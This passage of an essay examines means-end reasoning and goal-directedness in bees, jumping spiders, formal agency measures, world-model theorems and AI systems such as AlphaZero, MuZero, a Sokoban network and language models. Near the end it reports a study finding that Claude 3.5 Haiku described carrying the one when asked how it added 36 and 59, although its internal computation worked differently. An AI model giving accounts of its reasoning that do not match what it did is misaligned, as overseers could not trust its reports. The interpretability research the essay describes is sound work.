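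Bees also showed some flexibility in an earlier experiment with balls. Untrained bees watched a skilled bee move the furthest of several balls. When tested alone, they moved the closest one, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, and they could also use a ball of a different colour. So they were not copying the demonstrator's exact movements. They may have picked the closest ball because it was less work, or only because they came to it first.

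It is still puzzling that bumblebees almost never pull a string but are so good with a ball. Part of the reason may be that they roll balls without any reward, so they quickly discover what a ball does, whereas they seldom touch strings. They also had three times as long for the ball test as for a first attempt at the string. The most interesting difference is that the bees in the ball study had already learned that the ball could be moved and that the flower was worth reaching, and only had to combine these facts. The bees with the strings and the tabs were missing one of the facts they needed.

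If that is why the bees failed, researchers should be able to help them without rewarding the first step. They could let bees push loose blue tabs around with no sugar nearby, and separately teach them to open a box that has only a red tab. If those bees then moved the blue tab out of the way in the two-step box without a demonstrator, that would be much better evidence of means-end reasoning than the ball study. The blue tab would never have earned them anything, and they would have to move it before the red tab, even though they are naturally drawn to the red one.

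### Spiders that choose a route before setting out

People who write about small brains usually discuss jumping spiders alongside bees. Jumping spiders have excellent eyesight and stalk their prey instead of waiting for it in a web. Those of the genus *Portia* specialise in eating other spiders, which can be dangerous prey, and often take long detours to reach them from a better position. Carruthers counts jumping spiders among the animals with minds partly because of these detours.

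In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including several kinds of *Portia*. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The boxes were too far away to jump to, and the tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. Two roundabout walkways led from the platform, and only one went to the prey. To reach either walkway, the spider had to climb down from the tower, after which it could no longer see the prey. Sometimes it also had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one.

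All 15 jumping spider species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. The species are closely related and have similar diets, so the results don't count as 15 independent discoveries of the ability, and they are little guide to jumping spiders that eat mostly insects. But because all 15 species succeeded, the finding is unlikely to be a fluke in one species.

A spider that has never been on either walkway has no stored value for them and no forecast, learned from past trips, of where they lead, so it has to get its information about the route by looking. In its position, the two simplest agents in the two-room maze would have no basis for choosing a walkway. The ravens, by contrast, had earned food with their tokens many times, and the bees had been rewarded for moving the ball.

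In 1999, Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how the jumping spider *Portia labiata* chooses a route. They gave the spiders two routes to a lure, and in some trials one route had a gap. Before setting off, the spiders turned to look along the routes, and they came to spend more time looking at the complete one. A simple rule could account for much of this. Under this rule, the spider follows a continuous path with its eyes, starting near the prey and working outwards. If the path breaks off, the spider turns back towards the prey and starts again. It would end up looking mostly at a complete path, and could then head for the end nearest to it.

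If this rule fully explains the spider's behavior, then while the spider is scanning, the connection between the walkway and the prey determines where it will go. Once it has climbed down, it may remember only the walkway's location, much as a fly's FC2 neurons keep a heading. This is much like a Dyna agent's planning, except that the spider doesn't need a stored model of the world, because the layout is in front of it.

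An animal could choose a route in advance without representing an intermediate place *as* a means. A procedure for tracing unbroken paths would be enough, and one could have evolved in an animal that has no general idea that one thing can affect another. A satnav similarly finds a series of turns without understanding why someone would want to take them.

Even so, the spider on the tower comes closer to Camp and Shupe's standard than the hungry bird that flies straight to its store of nuts. The spider has to travel to the start of the walkway, where there is no food. It goes there because of where the walkway leads, even when this means moving away from the prey. This leaves open whether the spider still represents its end while it is on the way to the means, and whether it would abandon the means if it found that they no longer worked.

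There is some evidence that jumping spiders remember the prey they are after. In 2014 Cross and Jackson let *Portia africana* face a lure that it could leap at, then hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders leapt if the lure that reappeared was a different kind of prey. In 2017 they changed the number of prey while the spider was on a detour and couldn't see them. In most cases, these spiders behaved differently at the end of the detour from spiders that found the same number as before, so they must have kept some record of what they were after. David Hill reported in 1979 that *Phidippus* jumping spiders, when they can't reach prey directly, head for an intermediate point such as a stem that leads to it. On the way they stop now and then and turn to face where the prey should be, allowing for how far they have moved. An animal that had stored only the location of the stem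 would have no reason to look for the prey. *Phidippus* seems to keep both locations in mind at once and to tell them apart.

The second question needs a different experiment. After a spider left the tower, the experimenter could remove a section near the far end of its chosen walkway and let the spider see the gap from the platform. If the spider was using the walkway as a means, it should stop on the platform and look for another route, or climb back up for another view. If it had kept only a location to walk to, it should keep walking until it reached the gap. The experimenter should also show other spiders a similar change to the walkway they had not chosen, to check whether any change to the scene makes them stop.

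A spider that passed would still have shown means-end reasoning only about routes. In another part of its hunting, *Portia* uses trial and error. When it enters another spider's web, it plucks the silk to attract the owner. Jackson and Stimson Wilcox found that it tries different signals until one gets a response, then keeps repeating that one. If the response stops, it goes back to trying others. This works well against many kinds of spider, including some that *Portia* can rarely have met, and *Portia* doesn't need to foresee what any particular signal will do.

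## Whether behaviour alone can settle the question

If a *Portia* stopped at a gap in its walkway and looked for another route, a sceptic could accept the result and still doubt that the spider had been using the walkway as a means. Most animal tests have this limitation, because the experimenter sees what the animal does but has to infer how it chose. Dennett thinks the experimenter has less left to infer than the sceptic supposes.

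Taking Dennett's *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when they ignore its circuits and ask which move would be best for it. In Dennett's view, anything we can predict well in this way really has beliefs and desires. He had already written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it.

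This seems to make having goals depend on who is watching. *The intentional stance*, a set of university course notes, describes imaginary Martians who can predict every human movement from physics without considering what we want. From their point of view, we might have no more beliefs than a thermostat. The reply is that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict the paths of two people travelling to a wedding, one by train and one by bicycle, without noticing that both would turn back if the couple called it off.

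The thermostat is awkward for Dennett because his strategy of explaining behaviour by what a system perceives and wants works on it too. We can say that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted the room to be at 65. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" for such cases. An animal may seek food in many ways, prompted by different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so saying that the animal wants food tells us something new. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism explains every case.

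The agent with stored values in the two-room maze is harder to classify. While nothing changes, "it wants X and believes X is on the left" predicts all its choices. After X has made it ill, the intentional stance predicts that it will go right, but it still goes left. We can therefore use the stance to distinguish this agent from a planner, provided we consider what each would do in situations that may never arise.

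### A table with every answer

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour may not settle the question. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. His best-known example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives its next line. It converses like an ordinary person without working anything out.

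We can build a similar table for the maze. Each row lists everything that has happened to the agent so far and gives its next action. The row for "ate X outside the maze, fell ill, returned to the start" contains "go right", and other rows cover the swapped foods and the token. An agent with this table passes all three tests. But nothing in the table represents room L as affecting whether the agent gets X, so by Camp and Shupe's standard the agent isn't using the room as a means.

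Nobody could build a table listing a real animal's response to every possible sequence of events. With only ten kinds of event, a table covering every sequence of 20 events would need 10²⁰ rows. A rat that passes enough varied tests must therefore be using a method that needs less storage, but we can conclude this only if we know something about the size of its brain as well as its behaviour.

Another reply is that whoever filled in the table did the planning. That seems right, but it means the planner is the table's author rather than the machine. A Dyna agent also looks up its choices in a table, but it fills in the table itself.

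### A utility function for any behaviour

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as maximising a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. This sounds more exact than talk of wanting, but "maximises some utility function" excludes nothing. Take any system that never acts at random, and define

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the system would take, and 0 otherwise.

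For any system, we can define a function U that scores 1 if the system does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. The system always scores 1, so it maximises U. By this method, a goose that completes its rolling movement without an egg maximises completed rolling movements. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, which we could credit with the goal of setting it to 20°. An even simpler function gives every outcome a score of zero, and any behaviour maximises it.

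Functions like these only redescribe what we have already seen the system do. A real goal should also help us predict what the system will do when it learns something new. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that the way goals combine with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. If the agent with stored values had the goal of going through the left door, it would have no reason to change course on learning that the food behind that door was bad.

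### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It ends up in the square it chose 75% of the time and in the other 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.3 chance.

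Suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips in the opposite direction to the one it chooses. If the mouse was choosing right to get the cheese, it should start choosing left once it knows about the change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, however well it stops the water.

Thermostats also fail this test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will go on using it as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its programmers have frozen it.

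A fly-like learner meets the definition because it allows a system to find out about a change through repeated trials. Rajagopalan's flies adjusted to new chances of reward in this way. A planner also meets the definition, so it usefully separates systems that respond to the consequences of their actions from those that don't, but it does not identify means-end reasoning. To identify that, we would have to restrict how the agent finds out about the change, as the test in which the foods change rooms does.

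### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we assume it chooses at random.

In their simplest example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. MacDermott and colleagues predict the mouse's choices with

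P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the goal controls the choice. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the right probability, 0.8. They score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse actually did, which here is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Predicting by coin toss would score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, since its behaviour is just as systematic.

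The result depends heavily on which goals the researchers allow. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the highest score, as with the made-up function U. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the cheese ends up.

In the two-room maze, a planner and an agent with stored values get the same score as long as both keep going left. Suppose we then make X go bad for half the agents of each kind and record only their first choices. The goal of eating the better food now predicts all the planners' choices, so they score 0.69. The agents with stored values all go left, so the goal predicts almost nothing about their choices and they score close to 0. But agents with a successor representation also score 0.69. The measure summarises the results of a devaluation test, so it can't distinguish agents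 that behave the same way in that test.

It is also poor at distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a choice affects an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system must score at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the outcome. In the maze, the choice of door affects which food the agent gets only by determining which room it enters. The agent's score for entering the right room therefore can't be lower than its score for the food, whether it treats the room as a means or has come to like being there.

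*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections is that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. This objection is weak, because the measure gives a score of 0 in that case, and if a mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, its behaviour is no evidence that it wants cheese.

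A better objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can answer some of these questions. Balleine and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for a flavour they had just drunk their fill of, so they were not working for just any drink. There will always be a finer question to ask, but we can learn a lot about an animal's goals without answering all of them.

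### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that applying each condition requires us to make a choice that the system itself does not determine. For example, we could draw the boundary of a person holding a stick at the hand or at the tip of the stick.

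Their point about adapting has a surprising result if adapting requires a change in the rule that connects input to output. A fly-like learner then adapts whenever its stored values change, while a planner that always applies the same procedure to the same information does not, so the fly is the better candidate for an agent. If any change of output in response to input counts as adapting, both adapt.

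Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They are probably right that "agent" has no single correct boundary. But that doesn't make every difference between systems depend on how we look at them. Two cars either crash or don't in every frame of reference, even though their speeds vary between frames. Similarly, once we agree that the agent is everything inside the animal's skin, there is a fact about whether its first choice of door changes after the foods change rooms.

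### Competence at many goals requires a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that the world is its own best model, so agents could behave intelligently by responding to the world without representing it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) set a limit on this idea by proving that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain accurate information about the effects of its actions, however its makers designed or trained it.

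The proof assumes a fairly simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The proof also assumes that the agent has at least two actions to choose from, can see which state it is in, never chooses at random, and takes goals as instructions.

A goal can be to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually, and researchers can combine such goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, they might tell a robot either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time,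 this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show how to recover the agent's information by offering it bets. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time. We give the agent a choice of two goals:

- Press a red button, then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening at most k times.
- Press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening more than k times.

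The first button the agent presses shows which outcome it is betting on. When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a perfect agent presses blue. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it presses red. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65 for the chance that the lever works. With 100 pulls, the switch would come at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. We can build a complete model of the world without looking inside the agent by repeating this for every state, action and result.

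For a true probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent becomes competent at longer sequences and worsens as it fails more often. The maximum error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sequence length, so halving it takes sequences about four times as long. Ten pulls of the lever make a goal of depth 21, because each pull involves getting to the lever and then getting the right result, and the button adds one more. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 with 10 pulls and about 0.05 with 100. The agent may still know little about rare events, because an error of 0.01, which hardly matters for the lever, is ten times the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event.

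A second theorem covers agents that only need to bring about a state at the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to work. For example, in a world where every action has the same effects, every choice is equally good, so we can't learn what those effects are from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that we can't recover even a rough model of the world from such an agent.

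They tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model but is no evidence that agents built without one acquire one.

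### Where this puts the line

A fly-like learner meets the conditions of neither theorem, so the theorems don't separate flies from planners. Its stored values take account of later rewards, so it isn't limited to the next step. It also can't take on an arbitrary goal, because its values all come from the rewards it has had. It could learn to get through a ten-room maze reliably without containing any information about where each door leads.

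The theorem also gives no sharp boundary, because its guarantee becomes informative gradually as the goals get longer. For an event with an even chance of happening, the error bound at depth 3 is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, so any guess would satisfy it. An agent can also be competent at some goals and not others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that doing well at a limited set of goals can be enough to guarantee an accurate model of particular transitions. A jumping spider might therefore have a good model of routes but no model of how other spiders respond to its signals.

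In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) relaxes several of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that can't fully see their surroundings, as long as δ is below a half. The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Such an agent can wander at random until it has happened to pull the lever often enough, and the only choice that takes any knowledge is which button to press first. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If its goals were only about what it could observe, it might not need to know anything about the hidden states.

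Applying the theorem to animals would be difficult. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier proofs recover the agent's model by giving it explicit tasks and comparing its responses. We could ask a person to bet that a hatch will open at most seven times, but we can't ask a fly to do so. Experimenters can give a fly a few goals by making it hungry or thirsty, but these may not be the right ones for recovering its model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that when an agent sees only part of its world, even perfect choices on one family of bets do not in general reveal everything the agent needs in order to predict what will happen.

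### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose a visitor asks a hotel porter for directions between every two places in a town and draws a map from the answers. If the directions are good, the map will be too. The visitor would draw the same map whether the porter worked out each route from a mental map or had memorised a separate list of turns for each pair of places.

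An agent could likewise have a separate table of stored values for each goal. If the tables were good enough, the theorem would apply and we could recover an accurate model of the lever. But to choose between the buttons, the agent would only compare two numbers in one table. The information about the lever would be spread across many tables and the agent would never put it together, so it would contain a model without representing anything as a means.

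We could tell the two porters apart by closing a bridge. The porter with a mental map needs to hear about the closure only once to change every route that crossed the bridge, while the other has to correct each list separately. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the world never changes and that the agent is already competent.

A better behavioural test would therefore change one fact, tell the agent, and immediately check its choices for many different goals. Even if they all changed correctly, the agent could be using something like Block's table, with a separate set of lists for every combination of open and closed bridges. A town with 20 bridges would need more than a million sets, so a porter who kept getting the directions right would almost certainly be working them out, although we would know this partly because nobody can memorise that many lists. A computer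 might be able to store them, so with artificial systems it helps to examine their internal workings as well.

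## Artificial systems: search built in, search learned, plans written down

Researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial system, and they usually know whether its programmers gave it a way to search. Chess is a good first example because programs that choose their moves in very different ways can all play well.

### Playing without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess program that plays without searching. Its designers took 530 million positions from online games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, score every legal move in each one. This produced about 15 billion scores, which would have taken Stockfish 24 years to compute without running in parallel. They trained a neural network to predict these scores, and the program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest. It reached a grandmaster-level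 rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

This program resembles the agent with stored values in the two-room maze, but it has no lookup table. The largest network has 270 million adjustable numbers, far too few to store each score separately, and it plays well in positions it wasn't trained on. Stockfish did the planning, much as the author of Block's table did. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) notes that nobody has yet fully captured Stockfish's search in a network like this one. If a tournament began to score draws above wins, the program would keep playing for wins until someone retrained it.

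### Search that programmers built in

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combines learned values with search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes a position s and produces two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives each move a probability, and v estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves with a high p, moves that have led to positions with a high v, and moves it has not tried much yet. It then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

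The program learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

(plus a small penalty for large weights). The first term trains v to predict z, the actual result. The second term trains p to match π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. If the search used 600 of its 800 simulations on one move, π for that move is 0.75, and training pushes p towards 0.75. The next search therefore begins from better guesses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

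AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of the game, but its successor, MuZero, had to learn a substitute for them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how one network turns what MuZero observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. MuZero searches by applying this second network repeatedly. Its training requires the hidden states to yield good predictions of rewards, results and moves, but not to resemble the board.

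In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, they were worse, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout were missing. MuZero still played well because its search made up for many of these errors, but very large searches could make its play worse.

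MuZero has a planner built in, but in some games it can act largely from something like habit. More search time improved its play a great deal in Go. In Atari games, it already did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first choice. Extra simulations helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of searching.

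### Whether a searched move is a means

Suppose AlphaZero gives up its queen because, in its simulations, doing so leads to checkmate. The search keeps the future position after the sacrifice separate from the current position on the board. If one enemy piece stood on a different square and could prevent the checkmate, the search would detect this and the program would play something else. The sacrifice fits Camp and Shupe's description of a means quite well.

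The difficult part is their requirement that the agent not value the means in itself. The network gives every position a value learned from past games, including the position after the sacrifice, much as an animal learns to value a landmark on the way to food. But a position without a queen usually gets a low value. If the program plays the sacrifice anyway, it is because the search found something further ahead that outweighed the network's first estimate. When the network already rates a position highly and the search only confirms that estimate, the move is more like walking to a favourite landmark. So the best examples of means in AlphaZero's play are the moves it chooses because the search reversed the network's first estimate.

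The program's representation of its end is also limited. A v of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. If draws were counted as losses, AlphaZero could adjust only where its search reached the end of the game, because elsewhere it would rely on v, which doesn't distinguish these cases. An agent that forecast wins and draws separately could adjust immediately.

### A plan inside a network with no planner

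AlphaZero searches because people wrote a search procedure for it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in a network whose designers gave it neither a search procedure nor a model of its world. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

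The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates all of them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would track, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read these answers from the 32 numbers for the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the puzzle.

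When the researchers drew the probes' outputs on the grid as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can find a forecast of what the player will do even if that forecast has no effect on its moves. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the player's plan. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. In another 200 puzzles, they did the same with the routes for pushing a box.

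| Layer changed | Player took the long path | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often on the player's path, though still much less often than the real ones, so disturbing the network can be enough to divert it from the short path. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. It could not have done this if the arrows only recorded its next move.

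In one test, the player had to stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. With each update, the probes predicted the player's later actions more accurately. The network began to solve more puzzles with the extra time at about the same point in training as the probes began to find clear plans in it.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one. A process that only extended routes until they connected could produce some of the same examples. But the network clearly represents squares it has not reached, and that representation controls its moves. A square on the long route matters only because it connects a box to a target, so this is reasonably good evidence of means-end structure that nobody designed.

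### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style program whose network plays at grandmaster level even with its search switched off. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) investigated how it does this, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Altering the network's internal activity at the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. The study followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

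*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and that it considers alternative sequences of moves, although how much it does so depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the internal features behind each candidate move and found that the transformer works on different candidates largely in parallel.

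This is far from a proper search. In one of their positions, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, and any program that searched a single move deep would have found it. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 29%, and gave 36% to another move, a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to features that put too much weight on defence.

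Such failures may also occur because the network looks ahead but does not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead. Similarly, the mice that pressed a lever from habit acted on the outcome again once a drug had reduced activity in part of the striatum. In both cases, failing a behavioural test would be weak evidence that the capacity was missing.

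### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word and adding it to the text, so it might seem to have no use for a goal several words away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its researchers expected to find little forethought when they studied how Claude writes rhyming poetry.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers identified *features* in the model, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

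When they then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, for example, the model added a lone white rabbit. In the carrot poem, changing the same features anywhere except at the line break had no effect on the last word.

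The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. "Like" is a good candidate for a means, because the model chose it partly to lead to "rabbit". It is less clear that "rabbit" was itself a means to a rhyme. When the researchers forced the word "green" on the model, it often wrote towards "green" even if that didn't rhyme with anything, though it may have been unable to drop the word. They also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

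*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this into a definition, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Only backward planning involves anything like a means, because the earlier words help the model reach the later one.

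Researchers tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3 language models. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an". Switching off that model's internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening those features in models that had failed made "an" much more likely.

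A forecast might be enough to explain this. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that when a model is choosing between "a" and "an", its internal state already contains a good prediction of the word that follows. Such a model could choose "an" because it predicts "accountant", without choosing it *in order to* reach "accountant". It would then resemble the agent with a successor representation.

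Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with couplets separates the two more clearly. They weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they planned forwards. The researchers then removed the last word and found that the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The models had apparently written most of the line without preparing for the rhyme and found a suitable word near the end.

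*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models and found that a plan can be readable from a model's activity even when the model does not use it. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they got the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

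Planning in the fuller sense also involves considering options and rejecting them. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for traces of unchosen routes in a language model's internal activity. The planned test failed badly. Its probe got 2% of pairs right, compared with 20% for a method that used only the text and the model's choice. In a better-controlled version, the probe was right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Sion notes that this does not prove the model ignores the other routes, because the probe may have looked for them in the wrong form.

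All of this concerns models' internal activity. Models can also plan by writing the plan down, and most of what they achieve on long tasks depends on this.

### Plans in writing

A current AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program. The program gives the model an instruction, carries out the actions the model specifies, such as running code or opening a web page, and adds the results to the model's next input. The model often writes a list of steps first and revises it when a step fails. Agents now complete long paid projects this way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents by how complex their goals are, and requires an agent to break a goal into subgoals to reach the middle grade.

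A written plan such as "install the library so that the tests will run" looks like means-end reasoning, but a model that has read millions of plans could write a convincing one and then choose its actions in some other way. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

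That explanation was given afterwards. A plan can more easily affect what follows, because it stays in the text that the model reads before each action. In some agents, the surrounding program passes each step to a separate copy of the model that sees nothing else, so the plan must affect the actions. Where the model can also see the original instruction, it could act on that and ignore its plan.

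Researchers could test whether a written plan controls an agent's actions by editing the plan, much as Bush and colleagues edited the arrows in Sokoban. Suppose an agent has to get data from one of two equally good websites and has written a plan to use the first. The researchers change the plan to name the second and change nothing else. If the agent then goes to the second, the plan is controlling its actions. To check that the agent isn't just reacting to any edit, they would reword the plan in other runs without changing its meaning.

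This would still not show that the agent treats the steps as means. The researchers should also insert an unnecessary step into the plan, such as converting the data into a format that no later step needs. An agent that treats the steps as means should sometimes notice that the conversion is pointless and skip it, so one that converts the data every time would only be following instructions.

### The key and the missing door

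*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the second test, but with objects instead of written steps. The agent, which used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, moved through a grid described in text and reasoned before each move. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key. It picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

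The researchers then removed the door and left the key. An agent that treated the key only as a means of opening the door should have ignored it. This agent picked it up in 17% of runs. When the agent made a suboptimal move, it moved towards the key 75% of the time. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of these runs.

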